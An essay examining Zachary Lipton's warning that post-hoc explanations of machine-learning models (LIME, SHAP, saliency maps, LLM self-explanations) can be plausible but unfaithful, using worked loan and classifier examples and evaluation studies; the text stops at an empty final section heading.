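# Misleading but plausible: Lipton's critique of post-hoc explanations and the problem of false understanding

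## What post-hoc explanations are and how they are produced

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced after the model has been trained and without changing it. It may be a list of influential words, a heatmap over a photograph, a few similar cases or a sentence of prose. Lenders, hospitals and courts have uses for such explanations because people affected by a decision tend to want the reasons for it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) treated post-hoc explanation as one of two competing ideas of what makes a model interpretable, and warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. Later critics went further and argued that these explanations leave people believing they understand a model when they do not.

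### What a trained model contains

Supervised learning produces most of the models used in practical decisions. A developer collects many examples, each pairing an input with the correct output, such as a loan application with a record of whether the borrower later defaulted. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in the formula that turns an input into an output, until the model's outputs closely match those in the examples. To automate the decision, the lender adds a rule such as "refuse when the predicted risk exceeds 60%". *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using some form of AI.

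Training does not require a model to use the features that a person would count as reasons. The later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* illustrates this with a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them may learn to label everything orange a basketball. It will still score well on other photographs from the same collection, so its accuracy does not reveal the problem.

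A model's parameters and its input together determine what it computes, but the parameters are not in a form that anyone can read as a reason. In a large neural network, the effect of one parameter depends on the values of a great many others, and the same parameter contributes to unrelated outputs. Publishing the parameters does not help much. The French company Mistral released the parameters of a one-trillion-parameter model in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A person who read one of them every second would need more than 31,000 years to finish. Developers are in much the same position as outsiders. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

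### Lipton's division

Lipton divides the ways of making a model interpretable into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what further information one can get from the model, whether or not its workings become clearer.

A model can be transparent at three levels. The model as a whole is transparent if a person could take the input and the parameters and carry out every calculation in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that can be put into words, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is called decomposability. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians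 can prove that training reaches a single solution. They had no such guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote.

Simple kinds of model are not automatically transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too big to hold in mind, and a small neural network may be easier to follow. Weights can also change with the choice of inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

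Post-hoc explanations come in four forms in Lipton's scheme:

- **Text.** A second model writes a justification for what the first one did. Lipton describes a game-playing system whose explanations came from a model that had learned to reproduce the comments of human players.
- **Visualization.** Researchers render what a network has learned as a picture. In one case they altered an image so as to excite chosen units inside an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the training images included so many animals.
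- **Local explanation.** The account covers one output and the inputs close to it, and makes no claim about the model's behaviour elsewhere.
- **Explanation by example.** The system retrieves the cases that lie nearest in the model's internal representation: this tumour counts as malignant because it resembles those.

Lipton does not present post-hoc explanation as a poor substitute for transparency. Post-hoc methods let people keep an accurate but opaque model, and they resemble the way humans explain themselves, since people may well make a decision by one process and explain it by another. The boundary between the two categories is also blurry, because some post-hoc techniques try to establish what particular parameters do.

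The methods that follow all give local explanations in the form of feature attributions, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any classifier because it requires only submitting inputs and reading the outputs.

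1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts missing. In an image, a missing patch turns grey.
3. Run every copy through the model and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many parts it may use.

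The coefficients of that small linear model are the explanation. In symbols, the fit looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the original model, g the linear stand-in, z an altered copy, z′ the record of which parts that copy retains, and π(z) its closeness to the original. Since f may curve in complicated ways over its full range, g has to match it only in one neighbourhood.

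In a well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Twelve students mentioned the snowy background as something the classifier might be using, and ten trusted the classifier. After the students saw the image patches LIME highlighted, 25 mentioned the snow and three still trusted the classifier. The sample is small, but LIME helped students detect a real case of the basketball problem, and the result fairly illustrates what post-hoc explanations can do when they work well.

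It worked partly because a patch of pixels can contain snow. By contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the presence or absence of patches can't capture the tint. They also concede that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though one can measure how badly the linear approximation fits. In the journal version of his essay, Lipton adds a criticism of the settings, because someone has to choose the patches and, without a rigorous objective, nobody can say which choice is correct.

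### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to build SHAP, a method that treats the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order of adding them.

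Suppose a lender's model predicts a default risk of 30% for an applicant with neither a low income nor a short credit history, 50% for one with only a low income, 40% for one with only a short credit history, and 80% for one with both. An applicant with both factors wants to know where the 80% comes from. The two factors can be considered in either order.

- Income first: low income moves the risk from 30% to 50%, a rise of 20 points, and the short history then moves it from 50% to 80%, a rise of 30.
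- History first: the short history moves it from 30% to 40%, a rise of 10 points, and low income then moves it from 40% to 80%, a rise of 40.

Income's score is the average of 20 and 40, which is 30 points. History's score is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20 points. Together they make 50 points, so the explanation the applicant receives accounts for the entire rise from 30% to 80%.

The explanation leaves out how the factors combine. Alone, income adds 20 points and history adds 10, so if they acted independently the applicant's risk would be 60%. The other 20 points arise only when both factors are present, and the Shapley calculation assigns 10 to each. A different model, in which income always adds 30 points and history always adds 20, would produce the same explanation.

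| Factors present | The lender's model | A model with no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| Low income only | 50% | 60% |
| Short credit history only | 40% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Shapley scores (income, history) | 30, 20 | 30, 20 |

An applicant who reads "history: 20 points" will naturally suppose that a longer credit history would lower the risk to 60%. In the lender's model, a longer history would lower the risk to 50%, and the difference matters to the applicant if the cut-off lies between the two.

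With more features the arithmetic is the same but longer. For a set of features F, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and f(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. Twenty features already make over a million sets, so in practice software estimates the scores from a sample. Most models also cannot run with an input missing. SHAP therefore replaces an absent feature with what one would expect it to be, given the data, and takes the average prediction as its starting point where the loan example took an applicant with neither factor. The usual shortcut for this replacement treats the features as independent of one another, which incomes and credit histories seldom are.

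Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. This is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to other additive scores, but not a reason to think that additive scores suit a particular model. In one of Lundberg and Lee's test cases, the sickness score is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, each symptom gets a Shapley value of 1. A reader could not tell from the fever's value of 1 that curing the fever would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

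Lundberg and Lee left interaction effects to future work, and researchers have since studied them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, considers a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. A score for the name "Rodney" in the claim cannot show that its match with "Rodney" in the evidence was what mattered, so newer methods score pairs of words or pairs of phrases. These explanations can be much longer, since a text of a hundred words has a hundred single scores and ten thousand ordered pairs.

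### Gradient heatmaps

Unlike LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, gradient methods need enough access to the model's internals to compute a derivative. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For a given photograph and class, such as "dog", they calculated how much the network's score for that class would change with a tiny change in each pixel. They then displayed the size of each pixel's effect as brightness, producing an image the same shape as the original, which they called a saliency map.

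Near a particular image I₀, the class score S(I) is approximately the linear function wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the image at I₀. Each element of w corresponds to one pixel in one colour channel, and the map keeps the largest magnitude across the channels for each pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes all of w. This is extremely quick, whereas LIME took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network.

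People tend to read more into the map than a derivative measures. In the loan example, the derivative would give the change in predicted risk for one more pound of income, not the share of the 80% that low income accounts for. Where the model is very confident, the gradient may be close to zero, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, even though something in the input made it confident. The approximation also holds only near the given input, and Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

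### Self-explanations

A language model can also explain its own answer when a user asks for a reason, without altered copies of the input or derivatives. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, discuss these self-explanations as a way to reach people who could not interpret a table of attributions. As Eftekharizadeh (2026) explains in *What Would Falsify It?*, the model produces its explanation in a further computation that starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever drove the answer, and it may build a likely story from the answer alone. Chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, is somewhat different because the answer can depend on it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at proposing edits to an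 input that do change their own decisions, but it concluded that such explanations are useful evidence about behaviour and should not be treated as direct access to the model's reasoning.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish between two properties of explanations that recur throughout the debate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person who receives it, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output.

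An explanation can be plausible to a reader or faithful to the model without being both. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which make no sense as grounds for telling the two subjects apart. The explanation was probably faithful to the classifier, though, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

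Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to generate similar ones. Because it is trained to imitate what people write, its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing ties them to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

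## Lipton's argument, premise by premise

The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example believes an explanation because it is convincing, although nothing connects it to the model. Lipton had warned about such explanations four years earlier, in one paragraph near the end of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The paragraph leaves much of its reasoning unstated. Some of the missing steps are in other texts Lipton published between 2015 and 2018, and other researchers supplied the rest.

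### What Lipton wrote

Lipton first raised the problem in a 2015 blog post, KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. The post uses the example of a linear model that predicts diabetes. A program could pick out the features that contributed most to a prediction and put them in a sentence saying that you are likely to get diabetes because you eat a lot of sugar and have a high body mass index, although your frequent exercise helps a little. For a model with few features, that may be a reasonable description. But some models, for instance in genomics, have a million features, and the evidence may lie in tiny contributions from all of them. If the three largest contributions made up 2% of the total, a sentence naming only those three features would be true but would omit 98% of what produced the output.

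The post describes two more ways a summary can mislead. A feature can have a large weight but take the same value for 95% of patients, in which case it explains little about why the model's predictions differ between patients. A feature's weight also depends on which other features the model has, as with vaccination and flu risk, so adding blood glucose levels would shift weight away from sugar intake. These summaries mislead because they are short and the model is complicated, not because anyone is trying to please the patient. Lipton remarks that people often build complicated models precisely to capture patterns they could not have stated concisely.

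The 2016 paper adds developers' aims as another cause. Lipton cautions against blindly embracing post-hoc explanations, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands", because a developer may then optimize an algorithm to give "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton describes this as happening "inadvertently" in the first version and "deliberately or not" in a later revision, which also covers developers who mean to mislead.

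The revision also adds the game-playing system that imitates human players' comments. Lipton notes that its explanations may not describe the agent's decisions faithfully, "however plausible they appear". But he cites the wrong paper, *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent learned to play Mario Bros. from human advice such as "Jump on enemies". That agent was given explanations but did not produce any. Lipton's description fits the system in *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with the cited paper.

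Ehsan and colleagues set out to build the kind of software that worried Lipton. It was meant to explain an agent's moves as a person would, and they wrote that the explanations need not reflect how the agent really decided. Twelve people thought aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game about dodging cars and hopping across logs. The researchers used 225 of their remarks to write a grammar that could produce many similar sentences, then trained a neural network to choose a fitting one for each move. The network's input was the move and the board before and after it. It had no information about how the agent had weighed its options, so it could not report why the agent had chosen a move. Its sentences matched the grammar's choice between 69% and 80% of the time on three test maps, but this measures agreement with how people talk about the game, not with how the agent decided.

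The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine that their survival depended on robots fetching food in a version of Frogger. Participants watched three robots make identical moves. One gave human-like explanations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values, the numbers such an agent uses to rank its options. Participants were most satisfied with the first robot and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers. One participant said that the first robot's explanations let them "get into" its mind.

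Lipton's other illustration comes from hiring and college admissions, where a committee may say that it chose people for their leadership or originality. According to Lipton, journalists and social scientists have shown that such reasons "often disguise racial or gender discrimination". The only source he cites is an opinion article by Yascha Mounk about Harvard and Asian-American applicants, which is thin support for "often". Still, the comparison makes the harm clear, because a rejected applicant who hears an acceptable reason has no chance to contest the real one. It is less helpful in explaining how the harm comes about. A committee may deliberately hide its real reasons, but a program that draws heatmaps has no intentions and could mislead people only because of how someone designed or chose it.

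In a short essay, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) turned to the people whose demands developers were trying to satisfy. The title refers to a complaint he had heard in many versions, that doctors will refuse a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. Lipton writes that few researchers had asked what doctors wanted. Sometimes the only proof that a model was interpretable was that it produced "an appealing visualization". He partly blames incentives, since machine-learning conferences would publish a supposedly interpretable algorithm but not a paper on what "interpretable" meant.

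The 2018 journal version repeats the warning almost word for word and is harsher about the field. Lipton writes that research on text explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people what they prefer, and that visualizations also lacked a rigorous standard of correctness. He adds that people mostly use LIME on models whose gradients they could compute directly, and that it is unclear what they get from it beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient. The journal version drops an earlier passage where he asked how an explanation could be "proven correct and not merely appeasing".

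### What Lipton did not claim

None of these texts rejects post-hoc explanation. Lipton writes that a diagnosis model that points a doctor to similar past cases may be informative even if it doesn't show how it works. He denies that linear models are always easier to interpret than neural networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs that are hard to understand, while a network can use raw ones. He considers neural networks better suited to some kinds of post-hoc explanation. He also warns against giving up accuracy for transparency just to win doctors' trust, because the worse predictions may harm patients more than the added trust helps them.

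Lipton thinks explanations can have value even when they differ from the process that led to a decision. In his 2017 essay, he responds to critics who say that humans cannot explain their own actions either. He points out that these critics still ask other people for their reasons. As an example, he says that every speaker at the conference where he presented the essay could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California. People may lie, and their explanations may be incomplete, but he writes that dismissing all such explanations "tramples on common sense".

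Lipton asks researchers only to decide what an explanation is for and to show evidence that it serves that purpose. A method meant to help engineers find faults could meet this standard by helping them find more. That evidence would not show that the method gives borrowers the real reasons they were refused a loan.

### The argument in six steps

The argument below includes the later additions. "Sense of understanding" here means the feeling or belief that one understands, regardless of what one can actually do.

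1. People usually cannot check an explanation against the model, so they judge it by its plausibility.
2. Plausibility and faithfulness can come apart.
3. Developers select or train explanation methods for acceptance.
4. The methods therefore tend to yield plausible explanations, faithful or not.
5. Accepting an explanation produces a sense of understanding.
6. That sense is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

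Lipton stated step 2 outright. He said steps 3 and 4 could happen if developers optimized for approval. Step 1 is implicit in his complaint about correctness, and Jacovi and Goldberg later spelled it out. Others added steps 5 and 6, since Lipton warned about misleading explanations without mentioning a false sense of understanding.

Jacovi and Goldberg defend step 1 by arguing that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. This slightly overstates the case, because one can test a claim about a model without understanding the model. For instance, one can delete a word identified as decisive in the explanation and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss such tests, but they require skill and access to the model, and a borrower with a refusal letter has no access.

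Specialists often do without such tests too. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of 25 researchers, data scientists and engineers. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants, with the explanations in each pair produced by different methods. When participants thought that the two disagreed, they had to say which they would rely on and why. Of the reasons they gave, 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, 33% concerned the general merits of the method, such as its theory or how recent it was, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the matter, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The sample is small,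 but it suggests amending step 1 to say that people go by the reputation of a method as well as the plausibility of its explanations, neither of which involves checking the explanation against the model.

The newsgroup classifier and the imagined judge illustrate step 2. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the same point to language models, summarizing it as "plausibility is not source tracking". On this view, a language model that gives fluent psychological reasons for someone's choice deserves credit for producing a rationale, but not for identifying what led to the choice.

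In *HIVE* (2021), which tested visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. This supports step 2 less than it seems to because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model can give a wrong answer and a faithful explanation of it. The figure shows that convincing explanations often accompany wrong answers, but not how many of those explanations were unfaithful.

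*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) gives the fullest account of why developers would select for acceptance (step 3). Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. Suppose a 40-level decision tree describes a model well. A developer who cuts it to 10 levels so that people can follow it has made it more persuasive in Herman's sense, without intending to deceive.

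Researchers then test such methods on people, who tend to trust and understand explanations that match their expectations. Methods that happen to match those expectations score well, get published and become the starting point for later methods. If users have mistaken beliefs about the model, explanations that agree with those beliefs score better. Herman offered this as a conjecture, without data on how often it happens.

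A later review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three evaluated the method only by showing examples, and one in five tested it on users. In many cases, then, the approval that counted was that of the researcher who chose the examples. But two-thirds of the papers did more than show examples, so step 3 describes a good part of the field but not all of it.

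Lipton's argument also fits some methods better than others. The Frogger system learned directly from what people said, whereas LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the model's outputs. Human approval affects LIME and SHAP less directly, for example through LIME's limit on the number of features in an explanation, or through a user's preference for one method's results over another's.

### Selection with invented numbers

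Suppose a developer has 100 candidate explanations. Fifty are convincing and fifty are accurate, and the two traits are independent, so 25 explanations have both. If the developer keeps only the 50 convincing ones, users accept every explanation they see, where before they would have accepted half. The accuracy rate is still 50%, because 25 of the 50 remaining explanations are accurate.

In this example, selection has raised the share of explanations that mislead people because they are both convincing and wrong, from 25 in 100 to 25 in 50. It has not made the explanations less accurate.

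The result changes if the traits are correlated. In general,

share of kept explanations that are accurate = (number convincing and accurate) / (number convincing).

| Relation between the traits | Convincing and accurate | Convincing and inaccurate | Accuracy before selection | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Positively correlated | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% |
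| Negatively correlated | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% |

Choosing explanations that people like is an easy way to get more accurate ones if appeal and accuracy are positively correlated, but it discards most of the accurate ones if the correlation is negative.

Which row applies depends partly on the model. An accurate explanation will sound sensible if the model relies on what people would regard as good reasons, but absurd if it relies on an accident of the training data, as the newsgroup classifier did with the word "Posting". A developer who selects for plausibility may discard the absurd explanation even though it is accurate. Selecting for plausibility is therefore most likely to do harm when the model is faulty, which is when people most need to know how it works.

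Automatic scoring can have the same effect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that many metrics compare an explanation with existing human knowledge, which is independent of the model. If an image classifier relies on texture where a person would rely on shape, a faithful explanation of it could get a poor score.

There is little evidence about how strong the correlation usually is. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, concludes that likely causes "do not strongly correlate" with the explanations people find useful. That suggests a correlation somewhere between the first two rows of the table, although usefulness is not quite the same as plausibility.

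Training can have a stronger effect than selection, because selection is limited to the available candidates, while training can produce new, convincing explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this to language models and argues that an architecture optimized for plausibility "systematically generates coherent but ungrounded explanations". Step 4 doesn't support a claim as strong as "systematically". Optimizing for plausibility alone doesn't require explanations to be faithful, but some will be anyway, and how many depends on the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness.

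### From acceptance to understanding

Step 5 concerns the person who receives the explanation. According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale when it does not. Besides holding false beliefs about the model, people can misjudge their own understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, calls this the "illusion of understanding" and notes that even good explanations carry this risk. A borrower could have entirely accurate Shapley scores and still wrongly think that they show what a longer credit history would do.

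Step 5 is an empirical claim that need not always hold. Someone can accept that low income added 30 points to a risk score and still feel puzzled. But *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after seeing its explanations, yet predicted its decisions poorly.

Step 6 concerns whether such a feeling is evidence that an explanation is accurate. It is evidence only if accurate explanations produce it more often than inaccurate ones do. Assume for simplicity that all convincing explanations, and only those, produce a sense of understanding. If accuracy and convincingness are independent, 25 of the 50 accurate explanations produce the feeling and so do 25 of the 50 inaccurate ones, so the feeling is no evidence of accuracy. If they are positively correlated as in the table, the figures are 40 of 50 and 10 of 50,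 a ratio of four to one. A user who started with even odds could then be 80% confident that a convincing explanation was accurate.

These ratios apply to the original 100 candidates. Once the developer has removed the unconvincing ones, every explanation the user sees produces a feeling of understanding, whether or not it is accurate. In the positively correlated case, a user who knows how the developer chose the explanations can still be 80% confident in any one of them. But that confidence comes from knowing about the selection, and the user's feeling of understanding adds nothing to it.

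### Three strengths of conclusion

People who cite Lipton's warning draw conclusions of different strengths from it. The weakest is that post-hoc explanations can mislead. Lipton claims only this much in his paragraph's heading ("Post-hoc interpretations can potentially mislead"), and one clear case is enough to establish it.

A stronger conclusion is that post-hoc explanations tend to mislead. Whether they do depends on how heavily developers select for approval and on how plausibility relates to faithfulness. Both are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between methods and models. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) comes close to this conclusion. It accepts that plausible explanations can improve users' understanding, but advises explainable AI (XAI) researchers not to evaluate or optimize methods for plausibility, partly because doing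 so produces more explanations that mislead and manipulate users. This objection to plausibility as a target has much less force against a method that researchers designed and tested for faithfulness.

The six steps do not support the strongest conclusion, that post-hoc explanations cannot give understanding. They concern how far a person can rely on a feeling of understanding, and someone may understand a model without good evidence that they do. The stronger conclusion needs a further premise about understanding itself, for example that only a completely faithful explanation can provide it. That is a demanding standard. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since any explanation that simplifies a model loses some information about it. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the husky experiment, in which LIME's explanations helped students notice something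 true about the classifier.

Critics who describe what users gain as "ersatz understanding" lean towards "cannot". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her objection requires only the weaker "tend to", provided that the stakes are high and an interpretable model would do the job about as well.

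## Faithfulness: whether an explanation matches the model

Lipton's argument depends on explanations being able to be plausible without being faithful, and cases like the newsgroup classifier show that they can. It is harder to say how often this happens with the feature attributions in everyday use. Researchers have to measure faithfulness to find out, but an "accurate" account of what produced an output can mean at least three things, and an explanation can meet one of these standards while falling far short of another.

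### Three senses of faithfulness

The loosest standard is output agreement, which an explanation meets if someone using it to predict the model's outputs would usually be right. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, applied this standard to a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. For each of 8,922 codes, they trained a linear model to imitate the network. They defined the imitation as "perfectly faithful" if its outputs on unseen summaries were identical to the network's. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's. A similarly simple comparison model, trained on the true codes instead of the network's outputs, had a correlation of −0.20 with the network.

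Intervention agreement is stricter. To test it, someone changes part of the input or the model and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Internal agreement requires that the factors in the explanation take part in producing the output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) include both among their conditions for what they call causal faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, which trains language models with built-in explanations.

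Suppose a lender's model denies everyone who lives in certain flagged postcodes and approves everyone else. The lender has 1,000 applicants.

| | Low income | Higher income | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged postcode | 475 | 25 | Denies all 500 |
| Other postcode | 25 | 475 | Approves all 500 |

The lender tells the people it turns away that their income was too low. Most of them do have low incomes, so the explanation is plausible. Treated as a rule (deny people with low incomes, approve the rest), it matches the model on 475 denials and 475 approvals, or 95% of decisions. Yet changing an applicant's income never changes the decision. Someone who takes a better-paid job and reapplies from the same address will be refused again, and won't know to contest the use of their address.

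The 95% depends on where people with different incomes live. If the lender started taking applications from a city where the flagged postcodes were wealthy, the income rule would fit badly even though the model had not changed.

An explanation can also predict the effect of every intervention correctly and still misdescribe the computation. For example, one version of the model might store a list of flagged postcodes, while another looks up the average income in each postcode and denies applicants wherever it is below a cut-off. If both versions pick out the same postcodes, no change to an application would distinguish them, but "you live in a poor area" describes only the second. The difference may not matter to the applicant, but it matters to a developer who needs to know what will happen when the area statistics are next updated.

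SHAP can give either kind of answer here, depending on how it fills in a missing feature. Take a low-income applicant in a flagged postcode. The starting point is the model's 50% denial rate across all applicants. If income is added first, SHAP can fill in the postcode from other low-income applicants, 475 out of 500 of whom live in flagged areas. The expected denial rate rises to 95%, and adding the postcode takes it to 100%. If the postcode is added first, it moves the rate from 50% to 100% and income adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points to income and 27.5 to the postcode, although the model never uses income.

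If the software instead treats the features as independent, knowing that the applicant has a low income leaves the rate at 50%, so income scores 0 and the postcode scores 50. In this case, these scores agree with interventions, even though the features are closely related and the independence assumption looks like a mistake. To get them, the software runs the model on many low-income applicants from unflagged postcodes, a combination that is rare in the data.

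### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed how researchers tested faithfulness and found no shared definition. They identified, without endorsing, three assumptions behind the tests.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation is also unfaithful if, when used as a model itself, it makes different decisions from the original. The two postcode models are a counterexample to the assumption because they always make the same decisions for different reasons. A method that correctly explained them differently would be classed as unfaithful.

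The prediction assumption is that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use it to test stability, for instance by shifting every input by a constant and checking that the explanation doesn't change if the output doesn't. This requires some idea of what counts as similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two prompts that look the same to a person may not be similar inputs for the model. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, which is a problem for the model assumption too.

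Heatmaps make most sense under the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. The assumption was false in the default-risk example, where low income and a short credit history interacted.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against measuring faithfulness by people's judgements of quality or by human-made labels of which words ought to matter, since both favour plausible explanations. Helping users is not good evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached them.

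Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was unattainable, so they asked for graded measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Much of the research since then has still consisted of tests that a method passes or fails.

### Scrambling the model

One such test was already well known. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal demand that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers. They began with the layers nearest the output and worked back through 17 blocks until none of the learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify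 handwritten digits and items of clothing.

| Method | How it makes a map | Result with scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients to weight the features in the network's last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided BackProp | Takes the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Map stays the same |
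| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided BackProp maps | Map stays the same |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply pixel values by gradients; Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image | Map looks similar, but its positive and negative values are scrambled |

The result in the last row depends on how one compares the maps. The ranking of pixels stayed similar as the researchers scrambled more layers if they ignored the sign of each score, but when they kept the sign, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. The resemblance comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero, and the shape of the digit shows up whatever the network has learned.

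In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to a medical case. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

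They also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. Someone who sees the outline of a bird lit up beside the label "bird" will easily take the outline for the reason the network chose that label. This strongly supports the second step of Lipton's argument, because the picture is convincing but contains almost no information about what the network learned.

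### Replies to the randomization checks

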